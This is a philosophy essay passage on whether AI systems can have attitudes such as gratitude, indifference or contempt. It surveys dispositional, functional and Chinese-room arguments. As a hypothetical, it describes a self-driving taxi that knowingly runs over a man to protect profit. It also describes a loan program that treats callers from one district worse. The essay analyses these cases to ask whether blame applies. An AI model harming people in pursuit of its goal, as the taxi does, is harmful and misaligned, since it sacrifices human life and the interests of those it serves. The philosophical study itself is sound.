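Alfred is a regional manager who owes his position partly to Bertie, an older colleague who did him a series of undeserved favours. Bertie has since embarrassed himself and had to retire early, but he still rings up wanting lunch and gossip. Alfred goes, mostly out of obligation. He tells his wife sincerely that he is grateful, and before their lunches he dwells on Bertie's old kindnesses to try to feel it, though this doesn't always work. At other times he resents the connection and suspects he would have risen anyway. Alfred would react with gratitude if Bertie walked in now looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie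 looked sleek and confident.

Juliet, a white philosophy professor, sincerely maintains that people of all races are equally beautiful. She deplores racist standards of beauty, and she compliments her black friends' children more readily than her white friends' children. But on the beach her quickest judgements favour the white bathers. She has to make an effort to admire the old black men in a photography exhibition, and to restrain her admiration for the white models in a department store's advertisements. In her most reflective moments she suspects this about herself.

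Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful and that Juliet "kind of" finds all races equally beautiful. He compares attitudes with personality traits. Few people are wholly extraverted or wholly introverted. If someone is lively with friends and silent at parties, we describe when she is lively and when she isn't, without supposing that she must secretly be an extravert or an introvert. In the same way, once we have described how Alfred would act, think and feel in each situation, there is no further fact about whether he is really grateful.

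"Kind of" means that Alfred has a mixture of grateful and resentful dispositions, not that we lack information about him or that he is 50% sure of something. He may feel certain of his gratitude on Monday and of his resentment on Tuesday, but he has both sets of dispositions all week. Which part of the mixture matters depends on why we ask. If Bertie needs a reference, it may be enough that Alfred would write him a warm one. If Bertie wants to know whether he is welcome at lunch, the resentment matters more.

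Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that Schwitzgebel's changes to the older dispositional theories succeed, or that mixed cases give him the advantage he claims over theories of inner representation. Schwitzgebel's answer, "kind of" followed by a list, tells us that Alfred warms to a rumpled Bertie and not to a sleek one, but not why. A theory of the underlying causes might trace both reactions to a single fear of being in someone's debt. Schwitzgebel accepts that such explanations are worth looking for. He claims only that finding one wouldn't change the answer from "kind of" to "yes" or "no", which seems right in Alfred's case.

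### A system that acts the part and feels nothing

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have worked out what dispositional theories of belief and desire, though not of contempt, imply for AI systems. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they distinguish narrow dispositionalism, which excludes dispositions to have conscious experiences, from wide dispositionalism, which includes them. The narrow kind is still broader than the weak view, because it counts dispositions to think as well as to act.

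The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, which they quote, defines desire and belief together, without reference to experience. A person wants something if she is inclined to do whatever would probably get it, supposing her beliefs were correct. She believes a claim if she is inclined to do whatever would probably get her what she wants, supposing that claim and her other beliefs were correct.

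Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town inhabited only by language agents. One of them started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into her plans. She wanted to hold the party according to narrow dispositionalism, but on Schwitzgebel's wide version she was at most a borderline case of wanting to if she had no experiences.

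She would have a weaker claim to attitudes on other broad versions of the view. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent that never feels pleasure would want nothing. On Schwitzgebel's account, an agent can "kind of" have an attitude, because having one depends on how much of a pattern is present, and no single part of the pattern is indispensable.

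The expanded loan program leaves Ann on hold and closes her complaints unread. It also has something like cognitive dispositions, because when it learns a new caller's address, it changes its estimates of what she will put up with. But it feels no satisfaction at her refusal and no irritation at her persistence, so on the broad view it can at most kind of despise the people of her district. We say "kind of" for a different reason in Alfred's case. His gratitude comes and goes with the situation, so we should expect both grateful and ungrateful behaviour from him. The program may treat the district badly every time, and we say "kind of" only because it feels nothing.

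Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that feelings belong in the account. The usual objections to behaviourism use cases where mental states don't match conduct. In Galen Strawson's example, the weather watchers have beliefs and hopes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Schwitzgebel answers that they still have the right experiences and thoughts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a narrow dispositionalist can appeal to the thoughts alone, so the objections give no reason to include feelings. They also think we could know that a species of advanced aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

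They are right that the weather watchers example doesn't require us to include feelings. But Schwitzgebel also includes them because we want our descriptions of people to cover their inner lives. That reason is weaker for the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which people rarely feel anything about, than for love or contempt. Someone could reasonably be a narrow dispositionalist about belief and a broad one about contempt.

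### What Schwitzgebel says about machines

In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel says that an entity with no conscious experiences could at best be an in-between believer. He also expects that we will need a way to talk about what robots will do. If a robot nursing assistant rolls straight to the drawer where the pills are, we will say it knows where they are. If someone moves the pills while it is away and it goes to the old drawer, we will say it thinks they are still there. For this he coins the term "belief*". It requires the behavioural dispositions of a believer, and the cognitive ones so far as we can describe them in terms of behaviour, but no experiences.

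A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that models often failed such conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, told him that iron was two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, but then listed the elements in order and said that cobalt was. That finding is now dated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that treating early models as having beliefs was not always useful, but that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. Its tests used one-off decision problems and concerned beliefs, not attitudes toward people.

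We could define "contempt*" in the same way, and the expanded loan program might well have it. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk, and "belief" will come to mean belief*. That might do little harm for belief, but it seems riskier for contempt, because if a bank's customers hear that its program despises them, some will imagine that it feels dislike for them.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to credit language models with states we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, but that we should be more careful about consciousness. If feelings are part of the stereotype of contempt, then we should be more careful about attributing those feelings to a model than about attributing the beliefs and desires that contempt also involves.

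Another question is whether a system's outward profile could be evidence that it has the feelings too. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that if aliens behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume by default that they were conscious, since otherwise human beings would be strangely lucky to have consciousness. But that default doesn't carry over to machines designed to mimic the outward signs of human consciousness, because the design already explains the signs. So even if meeting the BetaHydrians would justify thinking that they felt something when a trade succeeded, a chatbot's saying that it is fond of you wouldn't justify a similar conclusion about it.

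The answer to whether a system has feelings may also be "kind of". In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026), Schwitzgebel considers the global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the mind broadcasts it widely enough for many processes to use. On the leading version, human brains broadcast a piece of information either fully or not at all. An AI system could make it available to only some of its parts, and then there might be no definite fact about whether the system was conscious of it. A future loan program built this way could be a borderline case of having feelings, and partly for that reason a borderline case of contempt.

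### Whose stereotype, and may a machine be excused?

If an attitude is a match with a stereotype, it matters who supplies the stereotype. Schwitzgebel's default is "our well-educated English-speaking peers", with narrower groups for specialised or local types of attitude. This is awkward for Ann, because the well-educated peers may mostly live in Beth's district and see nothing contemptuous in a demand for extra papers, while everyone in Ann's street recognises it as contempt. People who are often treated with contempt may be better at recognising it. Schwitzgebel does allow learning to change a stereotype, as research on sexism has changed the popular picture of a sexist, so Ann's neighbours could in principle correct the peers. Until they did, though, the account would seem to imply that the peers were right.

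A critic might also object that the stereotypes beg the question against machines, since people formed their picture of contempt by watching other people, and so it includes human feelings. Schwitzgebel presented his original account as one about when we can properly attribute beliefs to human beings, so applying it to machines extends it. But the bias is limited, because the account requires only that the feelings play the right part, not that they be human. The BetaHydrians feel success as a swelling in the shoulders, which no human being does, and that feeling still counts.

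A better reason for caution about human stereotypes is that an AI system's dispositions may not go together as a person's do. Stereotypes are useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others, so we can predict a refusal to help from a sneer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems can combine skills and deficits in patterns unfamiliar to us. If their dispositions toward people are also combined in unfamiliar ways, a program that leaves Ann on hold for an hour might still call an ambulance at once if she fainted on the line. That would be a reason to describe its dispositions one by one, without calling the whole collection contempt.

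Schwitzgebel is less strict about animals. We say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, although it will never say so and may have no concept of a tree. He suggests that we bracket, or agree to ignore, the linguistic part of the stereotype. Everyone knows that dogs can't talk, so this misleads nobody. We could bracket the feelings in the same way when describing the loan program, and use "contempt*" to show that we are doing so.

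Bracketing is weaker than an excuse. Joe's silence about his beer doesn't count against his belief, because he has the disposition and something is holding it back, but the program has no irritation with Ann to hold back. Bracketing is also harmless only where everyone knows what has been left out. That may be so for a program that scores loan applications, but it is less likely for a chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings. And while with the dog we ignore the talk and keep the excitement at the smell of the bone, with the program we would ignore the part of contempt that Schwitzgebel's liberal account was meant to restore.

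Indifference may not need bracketing. Someone who is indifferent to Ann isn't troubled when she is in difficulty or pleased when things go well for her, and doesn't wonder how she is. A program that feels nothing matches all of this. The counter does too, but it doesn't deal with Ann, whereas the program decides every day how long she waits. So unless the stereotype of indifference includes being able to care, the broad view seems to allow that the program is fully indifferent to her, even though it can only kind of despise her.

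## The functional view: an attitude is a state that guides action, felt or not

The expanded loan program could leave Ann on hold for either of two reasons. It may give callers' time no weight and do whatever is cheapest. Or it may give her time as much weight as anyone's but rely on a faulty table that lists calls from her district as recorded messages with nobody on the line. On the functional view, the program's attitude depends on the internal state that guides its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to Ann only in the first case, although she waits just as long in both.

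A defender of the weak view can also tell these programs apart, because correcting the table would change how one of them treats her but not how the other does. But on the weak view, the difference in attitude is just this difference in dispositions, whereas on the functional view, the difference in dispositions is evidence of a difference inside the programs.

Altehenger and colleagues have worked out in detail how an AI system could have such a state. They write about good will, ill will and the lack of good will, and their main example is a case of indifference.

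### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives an SUV taxi, and his main goal on the road is profit. He has learned that driving fast earns him more, that obeying traffic rules usually helps, and that breaking them can earn him even more when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the street. Travis can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would mean a long delay. It is dark and his passengers are too deep in conversation to notice, so nobody will find out, and Travis runs the man over.

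Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same things. It monitors its passengers and its surroundings, detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to reach its goal, and does it.

Altehenger and colleagues assume that Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to moral considerations. Tesber, a taxi, seems just as indifferent, so it should be to blame too, unless the word "indifferent" is only a metaphor when we apply it to a taxi.

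They have in mind a mild kind of blame, which consists of judging an agent ruthless or cruel from its conduct and disapproving of what it did. Philosophers call this blame in the attributability sense. It doesn't involve anger or resentment, and it doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. If you attribute a strike to the drivers' greed and your friend attributes it to the management's stinginess, you are both blaming someone in this sense.

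Even mild blame can protest against what someone did, show which norms we stand by, or start a conversation, if only with bystanders. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people. But a useful response can still be unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny, so we still need to know whether Tesber lacks good will.

### From a missing desire to a lack of good will

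The argument relies on an idea from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014), that to care about something is to desire it intrinsically. A desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic desire, in the way that wanting a train ticket depends on wanting to travel. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent cares about something if it intrinsically desires it, and fails to care about it if it lacks such a desire.
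2. If an agent's lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good explains what it does, then it shows a lack of good will and is to blame.
3. Tesber has an intrinsic desire to maximise profit, but none to avoid killing people.
4. Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people explains why it runs the man over.
5. So Tesber shows a lack of good will, and is to blame for running him over.

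The missing desire could be for just part of morality. If utilitarianism were true, wanting to maximise happiness would be a desire for everything that is right, and wanting to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing would each be a desire for part of it. Tesber has none of these desires.

Tesber must have some desires to be at fault for lacking the desire to avoid killing, since the counter Ann leans on lacks that desire too. Step 2 requires the missing desire to explain the act by way of the agent's reasons, and Arpaly and Schroeder take an agent to have reason, roughly, to do what best satisfies its intrinsic desires. Suppose that stopping would cost Tesber £20, and that we measure its other desires by how much profit it would give up to satisfy them. With no desire to avoid killing, it runs the man over. It would do the same if it had such a desire worth £5, but not if the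 desire were worth £1,000. A taxi with the £5 desire isn't wholly indifferent to killing but cares far too little, so the fault is the lack of a sufficiently strong desire, as Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge.

David Shoemaker instead identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, and T. M. Scanlon bases the quality of a person's will on her judgements about what she has reason to do. Altehenger and colleagues set these accounts aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. They acknowledge that they presuppose the desire-based account and can't fully defend it. If Shoemaker is right and Tesber has no emotions, then it doesn't care about profit either, and the parallel with Travis fails.

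### Does a taxi want anything?

Many people will deny that a taxi has desires. Altehenger and colleagues therefore test step 3 against four theories of what a desire is.

The standard theory, including Stalnaker's version, identifies a desire with a disposition to act or with the state underlying it. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency doesn't depend on a more basic one, so on this theory it wants profit intrinsically.

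A critic could object that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, because beliefs must help produce speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would mean infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia have no desires. They add that any theory broad enough to include infants and a wide range of animals will also include Tesber, or something much like it. But they don't argue for this second claim, and a theory could drop the speech requirement and still require something else that infants and dogs have and taxis lack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of belief and desire from the scientific study of human minds. A system built very differently from us might well fail its test.

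On another theory, a desire is a state whose proper function is to cause certain behaviour, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. In animals, such functions come from evolution or learning. Tesber didn't evolve, but Altehenger and colleagues think its functions could come from learning or from its designers' intentions. They argue that if design couldn't supply functions, even an android that processed information exactly as we do would have no desires, which they find unacceptable. The theory's implications are less clear when learning and design conflict. If engineers built Tesber to get people home safely but it learned to seek fares, we could say either that it wants to get people home safely or that it wants fares.

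Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory is based on reward. Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Because he didn't fully expect the smile, it makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way. Many AI systems learn similarly, through reinforcement learning. If representing a high profit produces a signal that strengthens the processes in Tesber that led to it, the theory implies that Tesber intrinsically desires profit.

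The reward theory and the weak view can have different implications for systems that behave identically. Suppose the taxi company switches off Tesber's learning before sending the taxi out. Tesber would still run the man over that night, but it would no longer have a learning system for profit to reward. The reward theory then seems to imply that Tesber has no intrinsic desire for profit, and so isn't greedy. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to prefer a theory on which the desire is the state that steers the taxi, however the taxi acquired it.

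The remaining theory ties wanting to feeling, as the hedonic theory does, so a taxi that feels nothing would want nothing. Altehenger and colleagues answer that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that some AI systems have them. This result is much weaker than the others because it gives us no reason to think Tesber does want profit. And if Tesber turned out to have feelings, it would no longer be an example of an agent with an unfelt attitude.

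Someone who doesn't think desires must be felt may still doubt that Tesber's tendency is a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he finds off, though nothing about doing so appeals to him. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it became disposed to act by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, and not through habit or addiction. Tesber's calculation in the lane would pass that test, but passing it doesn't settle whether profit itself appeals to Tesber, which is the doubt the radio example raises.

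### Why the rain matters and the aliens don't

The fact that Tesber would have stopped if it had wanted strongly enough to avoid killing people isn't enough to establish step 4, because we can't explain an event by citing just anything that would have prevented it. If aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, the crops wouldn't have failed, but it makes sense to explain the failure by the lack of rain, not by the aliens' inaction.

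Arpaly and Schroeder, who use this example, say that a missing cause must make a difference in nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. It could easily have rained, but aliens could not easily have made everyone immortal. Altehenger and colleagues adopt this as a necessary condition, not a complete theory of explanation by absence. They think Tesber meets it because its designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one in a different environment, and it would then have stopped or turned round.

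They use the same condition to answer the objection that their account blames too many agents. Dogs and toddlers also seem to have desires, and to lack the desire to avoid killing people. But biology keeps them from having such a sophisticated desire, so there is no nearby world in which they have it, and its absence doesn't explain what they do.

The toddler is an awkward case, since she will probably have the desire in a few years without anyone redesigning her. Altehenger and colleagues could say that her current mind cannot accommodate the desire, while Tesber's design, if flexible enough, already can. Psychopaths are a harder case. Altehenger and colleagues respond to the worry that Travis may be a psychopath by pointing out that many prominent theorists consider psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if Travis was born with a brain that could never have acquired any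 concern for others, there is no nearby possible world in which he stops for the man, and the condition exempts him as well as the dog.

Machines raise a similar problem. Two self-driving taxis could calculate and drive in exactly the same way, except that one has its goal in software and the other has it burned into a chip. Only the first is easy to change, so under this condition only the first would be to blame, though the second doesn't seem any kinder. We may be able to use the condition to tell when a missing desire explains an act, but it seems a poor test of indifference. A dog, for example, can be indifferent to whether a stranger lives or dies without our having to blame it.

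Altehenger and colleagues argue that even if their account implied that dogs and toddlers can be blamed, this would be less troubling than it sounds, because the blame is only a negative evaluation. They say much the same to people who find it absurd to blame a taxi. They add that if the conclusion is absurd, then either an interesting theory of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. That is a good reason to write the paper, but it doesn't make the conclusion any more likely to be true.

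### Engineered goals

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), raise a different objection to blaming robots. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build robots with emotions, consciousness and the ability to reflect on their own values. They still doubt that such robots would be responsible for their actions, because of how the robots acquired these capacities.

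They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants one of his philosophers, who has a rich life outside work, to be more like her colleague, who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. He can't persuade her, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with the colleague's. Afterwards she loves the long hours too, and she approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks the colleague is autonomous and she isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

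Hakli and Mäkelä think robots resemble the brainwashed philosopher, because other people gave them their goals and they can't get rid of them. People also owe their characters to genes and upbringing, but they can sometimes shed the values they grew up with. A soldier's son might become a mercenary under his father's influence, then grow sick of the killing, give up nearly everything he believed in and campaign for peace. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that machine learning doesn't give robots the same freedom, because a robot can't learn without a goal, such as a reward function, that somebody has to program. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't bear part of the responsibility for what they do together with human beings.

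Altehenger and colleagues reply that arguments from manipulation usually concern whether someone deserves harmful blame, and they don't claim that Tesber does. If Hakli and Mäkelä also mean to rule out negative evaluation, the objection is implausible. Travis may be ruthless because he had a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists altered his brain. This might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless.

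The reply seems right, at least about attitudes. The brainwashed philosopher does love her work now, however she came to love it. Hakli and Mäkelä could accept this, because their conclusion is about autonomy and responsibility. If a robot can't shed its goals, its attitudes are just more stable. The objection would be stronger against a program like the one whose thresholds the bank rewrites every morning.

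In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr raises the practical worry that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its builders to dodge responsibility. That could be a good reason to keep quiet about Tesber's ruthlessness, but it isn't evidence that Tesber isn't ruthless. Blaming Tesber also doesn't excuse anyone else, since Altehenger and colleagues allow that its designers or users may be to blame as well.

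### Indifferent to whom?

If the argument succeeds, it shows that Tesber lacks a desire to avoid killing people, but it isn't obvious that this amounts to indifference toward the man in the lane. Such a desire is that a certain kind of event not happen, so the desire-based account treats good will toward someone as a stance toward states of affairs. Grzankowski would say this is not the same as a stance toward a person.

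Tesber's action can express indifference toward the man only if Tesber also represents him as more than an obstacle. Another taxi might lack the same desire to avoid killing, but mistake him for a sack of leaves and run him over. It would have driven on even if it had recognised him, so we might call it indifferent to human life in general. But running him over doesn't express indifference toward him, just as a driver doesn't show indifference to a child by hitting a cardboard box that he had no reason to think she was hiding in.

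In the story, Tesber detects a man rather than an object, and it must have some notion of people, because it works out whether anyone will see and report what it does. But it may represent people only as passengers who pay and witnesses who complain. Travis, by contrast, knows that the man will be in pain, and perhaps that someone is expecting him home, and drives on anyway. If indifference means giving someone's interests no weight, then Tesber is indifferent to the man as long as it represents him as a person at all. If it means knowing what is at stake for him and not caring, Tesber may be too ignorant to be indifferent. The argument from missing desires doesn't show which definition is right.

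The gap is wider for contempt. Altehenger and colleagues give two further examples, a healthcare robot that shows good will because it wants to relieve suffering, and a combat drone that shows ill will because all it wants in combat is to kill people. Contempt doesn't fit easily with either, because the clerk may not want Ann to suffer, but he thinks she is beneath him, and that sounds more like a judgement of her worth than a desire. The functional view can allow for such a state if we can say what role it plays. Perhaps it lowers the weight that someone's word and wishes have in every decision about her. But an argument built only on desires doesn't establish that any program has such a state. It supports calling the loan program indifferent to Ann, but it would take more to show that the program despises her.

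Babic and Johnson King, who measure concern by decision thresholds, may offer a way to fill this gap. Altehenger and colleagues report that, on their view, an algorithm can have tendencies to treat some things as mattering, even though it makes no evaluative judgements in the usual sense. But Babic and Johnson King also deny that Arpaly and Schroeder's account applies to the decision-making algorithms they discuss. Altehenger and colleagues apply that account only to "full-fledged AI systems" such as Tesber, and it is unclear whether a loan program counts as one.

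### A mind in a minimal sense

Altehenger and colleagues accept that desires are mental states, and so that anything with desires has a mind "in a minimal sense". They deny only that Tesber needs a mind like ours, with consciousness, self-awareness, speech, emotions and a wide range of beliefs and wishes. This is reasonable, but it means they haven't shown that something with no mind at all can be indifferent to anyone. Their argument gives us a reason to call Tesber indifferent only if Tesber has desires, and in that case Tesber has a very simple mind.

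On the standard theory of desire, anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal probably wants that goal. If wanting something is enough for having a mind, the phrase "non-mental agent" is close to a contradiction, unless "non-mental" rules out only a mind in the ordinary sense. In that sense, Tesber can be a non-mental agent and also be indifferent to the man it runs over, but anyone who takes "non-mental" to rule out desires will misunderstand the term.

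"Non-sentient" would often be more exact than "without a mind", because it rules out feelings without ruling out beliefs or desires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the term in *Artificial Persons*, where they ask whether "non-sentient AI systems" could be persons. They also call today's AI agents self-directed, but mean only that these systems can choose among actions, adjust their plans after feedback and pursue goals without constant human guidance, which leaves open whether they have minds.

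A defender of the weak view can avoid the trouble by using "attitude" to name a pattern of treatment that requires no mind. This is less attractive on the functional view. Calling Tesber's aim a "goal variable" instead of a desire wouldn't change how the taxi drives. But step 1 of the argument connects caring with desires, so someone who says that Tesber has only a goal variable would need a new reason to think that it cares about profit, or fails to care about people.

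### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test for whether something has beliefs and desires. We take what he called the intentional stance toward a thing when we treat it as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict in this way, across a wide range of its behaviour, really is an intentional system, and that we don't have to find an inner state that matches each desire. Altehenger and colleagues leave his view out of their four theories because they think it fairly obvious that many AI systems would pass his test.

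His test has a practical advantage because it is hard to tell what the states inside an AI system are doing. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for matching the internal workings of language models to beliefs and desires are too fragile to give the results we need. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, which is closer to what the functional view requires.

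Dennett's critics complain that, on his view, whether a system has desires depends on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test of whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, but offers a more realist way to understand it. List suggests that passing the test is evidence that the system really is an agent, not what being an agent consists in, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

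List then argues that an AI system has free will, in a practical sense, if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and has causal control over its actions. None of these conditions requires consciousness. For causal control, the system's goals or representations must make the difference to its actions. Tesber seems to meet this condition, because it wouldn't have run the man over without the goal of profit, and with that goal it would have done the same in similar circumstances, such as in another dark lane a week later. The exact pattern of currents in its circuits is too detailed to explain the act, because many slightly different patterns would have led to the same result. List also thinks that a system can have real alternatives even if its software is deterministic, because a description of it as an agent leaves out most of the detail that determines what it will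 do.

List requires the explanation in terms of agency to be better than its rivals, so that thermostats don't count as having free will. A mechanical explanation of a thermostat is simpler than saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and works just as well. The same is true of a basic chess computer, and presumably of the original loan program, which turns an address into a score. The expanded program is a better candidate for agency. We could perhaps explain the long waits, the extra papers and the unread complaints one by one, but the goal of keeping costs down explains them all and would help us guess what the program will try next.

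Some current systems may already pass. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by language models and found that they had goals, made genuine choices and controlled their actions. But *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. List can reply that he defines free will by what it helps us explain, not by how most people use the term.

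List requires less than the functional view does to credit a system with desires, but he thinks moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which animals arguably lack even when they choose freely. He could therefore agree that Tesber chose to run the man over and still deny that it was morally responsible.

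## The strong view: attitudes require understanding or recognition of the other person

On the strong view, an agent can hold an attitude toward someone only if it has the kind of understanding the clerk has of Ann. He knows that she is a person, what the loan means to her, and that she could fairly ask him why he refused it, and he despises her anyway. A defender of this view can accept that Tesber has goals and chooses how to pursue them, and still deny that it is indifferent to the man in the lane, because it doesn't understand him in this way.

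Some philosophers argue that machines can't hold attitudes toward people because a program's states aren't about anyone, others because a program never acts for reasons, and others because it can't recognise a person as someone it has to answer to. A system could meet one of these requirements and fail another. A dog that cowers from the vet, for example, is afraid of her but doesn't think she owes it an explanation. Infants, dogs and emotionally detached adults all plainly hold attitudes toward people, so anything that one of them lacks can't be required for attitudes in general, though it might still be required for respect.

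### Is the program's score about Ann?

The name "Ann" on a loan form refers to Ann only because people use it that way. If the wind blew the same letters into a sand dune, they wouldn't refer to anyone. Philosophers say the name on the form has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who write and read it. A clerk's thoughts about Ann seem to have original intentionality, meaning that they are about her without anyone having to interpret them.

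In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is never enough by itself to give a system intentionality. He held that an adding machine literally understands nothing, and that we speak metaphorically when we say it knows how to add or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He thought we use these metaphors because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

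His main target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, although this isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

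Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, not knowing that he is answering questions about a story. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. The argument is then short:

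1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs it and doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the underlying principle as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics". In other words, rules for handling symbols by their shapes don't determine what the symbols mean.

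We could put the man in the lender's back office. He takes in slips with symbols for addresses and incomes, follows the rulebook, and hands out a symbol that means "refuse". He has no idea that he is dealing with loans, let alone with Ann, so he can hardly despise her.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

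This answer is weaker than it looks. A tapeworm wholly inside a man can be well fed while he starves, and a system that someone carries in his head might likewise understand what he doesn't. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. If they thought only in Chinese, none of them would understand English, but together they could produce a person who did. But these examples show only that the system might understand Chinese. Searle is right that his critics need a reason to think it does, other than the quality of its answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

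Another reply is to connect the symbols to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of his symbols would come from a camera and others would move the arms, but he still wouldn't know what any of them meant. But if the critics are right about the whole system, his failure to understand the symbols matters no more in the robot than it did in the room.

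Connections to the world also allow a system to be wrong about whom it is dealing with. Suppose the clerk mistakes Beth for Ann and sneers at her. Beth gets the sneer, but the contempt is for Ann, and he will apologise when he sees his mistake. Suppose also that the expanded loan program identifies callers by their voices and wrongly matches Beth's voice to a customer in Ann's district. It leaves her on hold, detects the error, and puts her straight through. We would naturally say that the program took Beth for someone from the district, and it can correct the mistake without anyone interpreting its symbols. This is a thin kind of aboutness, and Searle would probably call it another metaphor. But it means that the program's treatment of people is directed at someone, whereas a falling branch isn't directed at the person it hits.

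Searle holds that human and animal intentionality comes from the causal powers of the brain, so requiring original intentionality doesn't rule out obvious cases such as dogs, infants and detached clerks. He also allows for artificial minds, since he thinks that brains are machines and that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. He denies only that a program could supply those powers.

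By 2010, Searle was presenting the argument as one about consciousness as well as intentionality. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the original thought experiment doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness, and that someone could hold that a program creates understanding but not consciousness. *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room* treats the thought experiment as a failed counterexample to artificial intelligence, but still prefers something close to its conclusion, the view that intentionality is a basic relation found in biological phenomena.

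So the Chinese room is a reason not to infer from a program's fluent answers that it has Ann in mind, but it doesn't show that nothing inside the program is about her.

### Doing the right thing for no reason

Even if the program's states are about Ann, it may not be refusing her for a reason. The clerk has reasons, though bad ones. If he lent her the money, we could also ask whether he did it to help her or to impress his manager.

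Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised this problem in 2015 about autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack their targets without a human operator. They argued that programmers would have to reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that nobody can do this. They cited the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critique of their paper, objects that a machine could learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. This objection has become stronger, since language models learn most of what they can do from examples.

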